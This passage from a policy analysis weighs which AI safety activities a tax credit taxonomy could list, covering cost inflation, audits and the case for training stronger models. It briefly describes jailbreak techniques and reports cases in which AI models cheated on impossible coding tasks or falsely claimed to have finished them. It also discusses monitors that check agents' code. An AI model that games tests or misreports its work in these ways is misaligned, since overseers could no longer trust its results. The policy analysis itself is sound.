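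A developer could wrongly pass if it builds 500 hacking exercises with automatic scoring, tests its current model on them and files a good report, but a year later trains its next model on the same exercises until that model is an excellent hacker. Exercises that can score a model can usually train one too. The 2-point rule would not prevent this, because the evaluation leaves the tested model unchanged and the harm appears in a different model after the state has paid. The entry therefore bans training on the material, but to enforce the ban, an inspector would have to search the training data of every later model.

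Evaluation tools fit the taxonomy's enabling route better than anything else on the trial list. The EU's climate criteria treat a similar service, accredited energy audits of buildings, as an enabling activity, and an audit needs to do little more than match that description to pass the contribution test.

The European Commission said the criteria for manufacturers on the enabling route should depend mainly on the nature of the product. That works for wind turbines because they have few uses apart from generating clean electricity. But an evaluation tool could also help to train an AI to hack better, so we can't tell from its nature alone whether it does good.

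The EU criteria for climate software offer a stricter model, because customers must use the software "predominantly" to provide data that helps cut emissions. But an evaluation tool that customers used 60% of the time for release decisions and 40% for training would pass a similar test, and the state would subsidise both uses.

An enabling activity must also avoid locking in assets that undermine long-term goals. An evaluation tool could cause such lock-in if the law named it as the standard test and developers then trained their models to do well on it. Approving the tool for only one year at a time would reduce that risk.

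### Training a model to refuse harmful requests

| Part | Draft text | Could it be a number? |
|---|---|---|
| Description | Training that makes a model refuse requests for help with serious harm | No |
| Contribution | The share of harmful requests that the model answers falls by at least half on three kinds of attack and on a hidden test | Yes |
| Harm | The 2-point rule, and refusals of harmless requests rise by no more than 1 point | Yes |
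| Safeguard | An outside tester holds the hidden test | No |
| Document | A training plan fixed in advance, and every test result | No |

This entry is the easiest to write because Chen and colleagues have already built most of it. Their jailbreak tests disguise harmful requests by adding text that interferes with the model's safeguards, asking the model to play a role, or rewording the request. They found that working against only one benchmark did not improve results on other tests, which is a good reason to require several benchmarks.

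Before training, each AI agent also had to write a short paper describing its method and data. The researchers froze the paper before anyone saw a result, and a monitor compared it with the actual code. A tax authority could ask companies for a paper frozen and checked the same way, so that they couldn't invent a safety purpose after seeing their scores.

A project should pass if it cuts harmful answers from 20% to 8% on each kind of attack and from 22% to 10% on the hidden test, and barely changes the model otherwise. For example, if refusals of harmless requests rise from 3% to 3.5% and general ability rises by half a point, all the results are within their limits.

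The same numbers can support an inflated claim. Suppose a developer spends €40 million making its chatbot friendlier and better at programming, then €2 million on a final stage that teaches it to refuse. It measures the model only before and after the final stage, so the gains in programming don't count against it. The criteria test the work correctly but don't measure its cost, so the developer can assign €8 million of shared salaries and computing costs to the final stage and claim for €10 million.

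Officials could at least compare the claim with known costs. In an early experiment, Chen and colleagues used an AI agent to train an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8. With only about 2,400 training examples, the resulting model came close to the released model's alignment scores. The experiment covered only ten faults, but it suggests that a very large bill for fixing a known fault deserves an explanation.

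Anthropic says that training from human feedback was safety research, partly because later safety methods depended on it. It also says that techniques like this are often economically valuable. The numbers in this entry don't show whether a company would have done the work without the credit.

### Securing model weights

| Part | Draft text | Could it be a number? |
|---|---|---|
| Description | Measures that prevent the theft of a model's weights | No |
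| Contribution | Outside specialists with a stolen staff password fail to copy the weights within 30 days | Partly |
| Harm | The defences do not keep out regulators or outside evaluators | No |
| Safeguard | The specialists have no financial tie to the supplier of the defences | No |
| Document | A confidential certificate from the specialists | No |

In its safety roadmap, Anthropic uses a wider definition of security that also covers sabotage and manipulation of its models. A list that used this definition would include more useful work, but also a good part of a company's ordinary IT spending.

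If a developer cuts the number of employees who can copy the weights from 800 to 40 and blocks large transfers out of its network, and the specialists then fail to get the weights out, the project should pass. The criterion is a level of protection rather than an improvement, because otherwise a careless company could get credit for cutting access to 40 people while a careful one that started with 40 got none.

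If the test is a required level of security, the state may pay for protection that a developer would have bought anyway. A developer building a €300 million data centre might claim €30 million for guards, fences and locked cages. The specialists who test these defences would fail to get in, but the developer's insurer and customers would have demanded the same protection, so the state would pay €6 million for no extra security.

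This entry relies on outside specialists, much as the European Commission relied on independent verifiers for its more complex climate criteria. Publishing a detailed account of the defences wouldn't be a substitute, because it would help a thief.

### Automated AI alignment research on frontier models

| Part | Draft text | Could it be a number? |
|---|---|---|
| Description | Using AI agents to propose, run or check alignment research with the most advanced models | No |
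| Contribution | A method works on a hidden test, or two outside teams reproduce the finding | The hidden test, yes; the value of a finding, no |
| Harm | The 2-point rule, and none of the claimed computing time goes into training a more capable model | Yes, if the records are good |
| Safeguard | A separate monitor checks the agents' code, and a named researcher signs the conclusions | No |
| Document | A log of every run and of the computing time it used | Yes |

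A project like the one by Chen and colleagues should pass the tests where known faults are concerned. It could also be cheap, since five agents working the full 48 hours at about $4 an hour each would cost about $960, not counting the chips and the supporting agents. Anyone who claimed tens of millions under this entry would have to show what the money had bought.

Whether computing power was used for safety research is hard to check from a hardware bill. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) quotes Anthropic's description of its computing power as "a single, fungible pool" that it can move between uses. The same chips could run a safety experiment in the morning and train a commercial model in the afternoon. A usage log would have to record each job, and somebody would have to decide which jobs were safety research.

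*Automated alignment is harder than you think* separates "crisp" tasks, which have clear criteria for success, from "fuzzy" ones, on which experts may reasonably disagree. Writing the code for an experiment is a crisp task, while deciding what 20 experiments imply about the safety of the next model is a fuzzy one. The paper argues that human judgement on fuzzy tasks can be systematically wrong.

A wrong pass is most likely here. Suppose agents run three kinds of test on a new model and conclude that it is safe. If each test misses a dangerous model 10% of the time and the tests are independent, all three will miss it once in a thousand cases. But if all three depend on the same false assumption, they could all miss it 10% of the time. Two outside teams could reproduce every result and still repeat the mistake.

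According to the paper, reviewers will probably find agents' errors harder to spot than human ones, partly because developers train the agents to produce work that people approve of. It cites tests in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on impossible coding tasks 45% of the time, and in which GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing a task in 29% of samples. Many errors like these are still fairly easy to catch, but the concern is harder research, where reviewers have no known answers to check the work against.

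### Whether safety research needs a stronger model

The counterpart of gas would be an entry for training a more capable model on the ground that safety research needs it. Developers do make this argument. Anthropic gave four reasons in 2023 for doing safety research on frontier models:

- the most serious problems may appear only in systems close to human ability;
- some safety methods work only on large models;
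- researchers need to see how methods change as models grow;
- if large models turn out to be dangerous, only work on large models is likely to prove it.

*The Checklist*, a plan written from inside Anthropic, likewise says that the company's safety work "depends in large part on our access to frontier technology". Anthropic also admitted that research meant to improve safety could speed up the arrival of dangerous systems.

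Anyone making the argument under the taxonomy's transitional route would first have to show that no feasible alternative exists. Chen and colleagues provide some evidence that one does. They developed their methods on models with about 2 to 7 billion parameters (the numbers that a model learns in training), and most of the gains carried over to larger models. They also ran successful searches directly on models with 32 and 72 billion parameters. But they studied known faults, and their research agents ran on a far more capable model.

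Their study therefore supports using strong models for research, which is different from training a new one. *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, allows a similar distinction. It suggests letting companies automate AI research only with models that finished training perhaps nine months earlier, ideally with an exception for safety research. The exception makes sense because newer models may help with safety, but a developer could use such a model without receiving public money to build the next one.

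Lawyers would argue over what "feasible" means, as they did with gas. ClientEarth (2022) challenged the Commission's view that gas plants had no feasible low-carbon alternative. In Austria's case, the General Court accepted that an alternative must be available on a sufficient scale. On that reading, a developer might win by arguing that small models are useful but can't answer every important question.

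The activity must also support a transition along a defined path. Climate law uses the 1.5 °C goal to define this path. The closest candidate for AI is AI Futures Project's example of limiting existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or a permanent loss of human control, to about 1% a month. Outside assessors would estimate the risk, so applying this numerical limit would depend on their judgement.

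A transitional activity must match the best performance in its sector. Only a few companies train frontier models, and the safest of them could still be unsafe. The condition would favour the most careful developer, which has some value, but it wouldn't show that the developer's training run was acceptable.

The requirement not to hamper better alternatives is harder to meet. A training run uses chips that could have gone to safety experiments. In Gan's model, slower capability research also gives safety knowledge more time to build up before each new level of capability arrives, though this result follows from the model's assumptions, not from observation. A developer could reply that a stronger AI model would do better safety research, but the developer would then have to show that this benefit outweighs the lost time, which nobody can measure in advance.

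Finally, the activity must not lock in harmful assets over their economic lifetime. The drafters would need to explicitly count effects that outlast a model's commercial life, which may be only a year or two. Unlike a gas plant, which its owner can shut down, stolen weights can't be recalled, and researchers can't be made to forget a better training method. If the test ignored these effects, a model would do well simply because its commercial life is short.

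The actual gas criteria show even more clearly why the comparison fails. Under the route for higher-emission plants, a new gas plant must replace a dirtier one and can have at most 15% more capacity. The AI counterpart would be a model that replaces a more dangerous one and is only slightly more powerful, but developers are asking for one that does much more than the last. They can also repeat their argument with every generation, since there will always be some question that only the next model could answer.

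The claim is strong enough to justify listing safety experiments on frontier models that already exist. It doesn't justify listing the training run.

### What a wrong entry costs

A 20% credit on €10 million of wrongly listed spending costs the state €2 million. If the list is used only for disclosure, the same error costs the state nothing directly, but a company that spends €100 million in total would overstate the share it spends on safety by 10 percentage points.

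A listed training run would be far more expensive. If one run cost €1 billion, the credit would pay €200 million, as much as it would for 100 wrongly listed projects costing €10 million each. The potential claims are large. Gan calculates from one frontier lab's 2026 accounts that at least 73% of its computing spending went to something other than serving paying customers. An error in describing one broad activity could therefore matter more than many errors in individual thresholds.

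Audits would recover some of the money, but to deter false claims the penalty has to reflect how often audits happen. If the tax authority checks one claim in ten, a dishonest developer keeps the €2 million nine times out of ten. To remove the expected profit, the fine would have to be nine times the credit, or €18 million on top of repayment. A legislature could hardly impose such a fine on a company for reading "unsafe behaviour" more generously than the inspector did.

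A cap on the whole scheme is easier to defend. AI Futures Project proposes requiring companies to use a minimum share of their computing power for safety research. The share would start at around 5%, low enough to be tolerable even if companies used all of it for capabilities, and rise to perhaps 25% if the results were good. A credit could also start small and grow if the results were good. A budget of €50 million a year would support €250 million of work and limit the direct loss to that €50 million a year.

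### Four ways to build the list

A government could put the five entries into a single pass-or-fail list, grade them in three colours, list only the clearest cases, or state broad principles and have a panel rule on each project.

| Entry | Pass or fail | Three colours | Short list of clear cases | Principles and rulings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Badly: early work has no number to meet | Fairly: early work could be amber | Badly: mostly left out | Well, with good experts |
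| Dangerous-capability evaluations | Fairly: weak efforts can pass | Well: weak efforts could be amber | Fairly: outside evaluations only | Well, with good experts |
| Refusal training | Well, except for inflated costs | Well, except for inflated costs | Well, except for inflated costs | Badly: too many routine claims |
| Securing weights | Fairly: pays for ordinary security | Badly: pays for half-finished defences | Well, if the entry is narrow | Fairly: rulings must stay secret |
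| Automated alignment research | Badly: mixes crisp and fuzzy work | Badly: no colour fits uncertain findings | Fairly: known faults only | Badly: convincing errors get through |

A pass-or-fail list suits refusal training because officials can state most of the conditions for it as numbers. Such a list works poorly for interpretability, where drafters must choose between a test that excludes early research and a description that admits almost anything. They face the same choice with automated research once it goes beyond known faults.

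With three colours, an evaluation by a rushed team could be rated amber and receive 10% instead of 20%, or €1 million on a €10 million project. That is fairer than treating it as either excellent or worthless. But partial credit makes little sense for securing model weights, because a thief needs only one way in and a half-finished defence may protect nothing. Amber would also be the obvious category for a training run defended by the stronger-model argument, just as some members of the taxonomy's expert Platform wanted it for gas. At the 10% rate, the €1 billion training run would still receive €100 million.

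A short list might cover refusal training against known attacks, tests by outside evaluators and a narrow set of defences for model weights. It leads to fewer expensive mistakes than the other designs, but it leaves out most interpretability work and the harder parts of automated research, which a separate grant programme could support.

Broad principles would let a panel judge each project on its merits, which suits early interpretability research best. But the panel would also receive too many routine claims for refusal training. If it received 400 claims a year and each took two experts five days, it would need about 20 full-time experts, many of whom would have worked for the claimants. Companies would also find it hard to plan, because a credit can change a company's budget only if the company can predict whether it will get the credit.

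The panel's hardest question is how to separate safety research from capabilities research. AI Futures Project thinks regulators will struggle to do this, so it proposes that companies publish the results and most of the code from the computing they devote to safety. Auditors would decide case by case what a company could keep secret. A company that used this computing for capabilities research would pay for all of the work, and its rivals would share the benefit.

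A tax credit would weaken that deterrent slightly, because the state would pay a fifth of the cost. Publication would also spread any capability gain to every competitor, which is the harm the 2-point rule is meant to prevent. Requiring publication would still be useful for interpretability and refusal training. The details of model security and dangerous-capability tests are often too risky to publish, so the panel would have to rely on confidential inspections.
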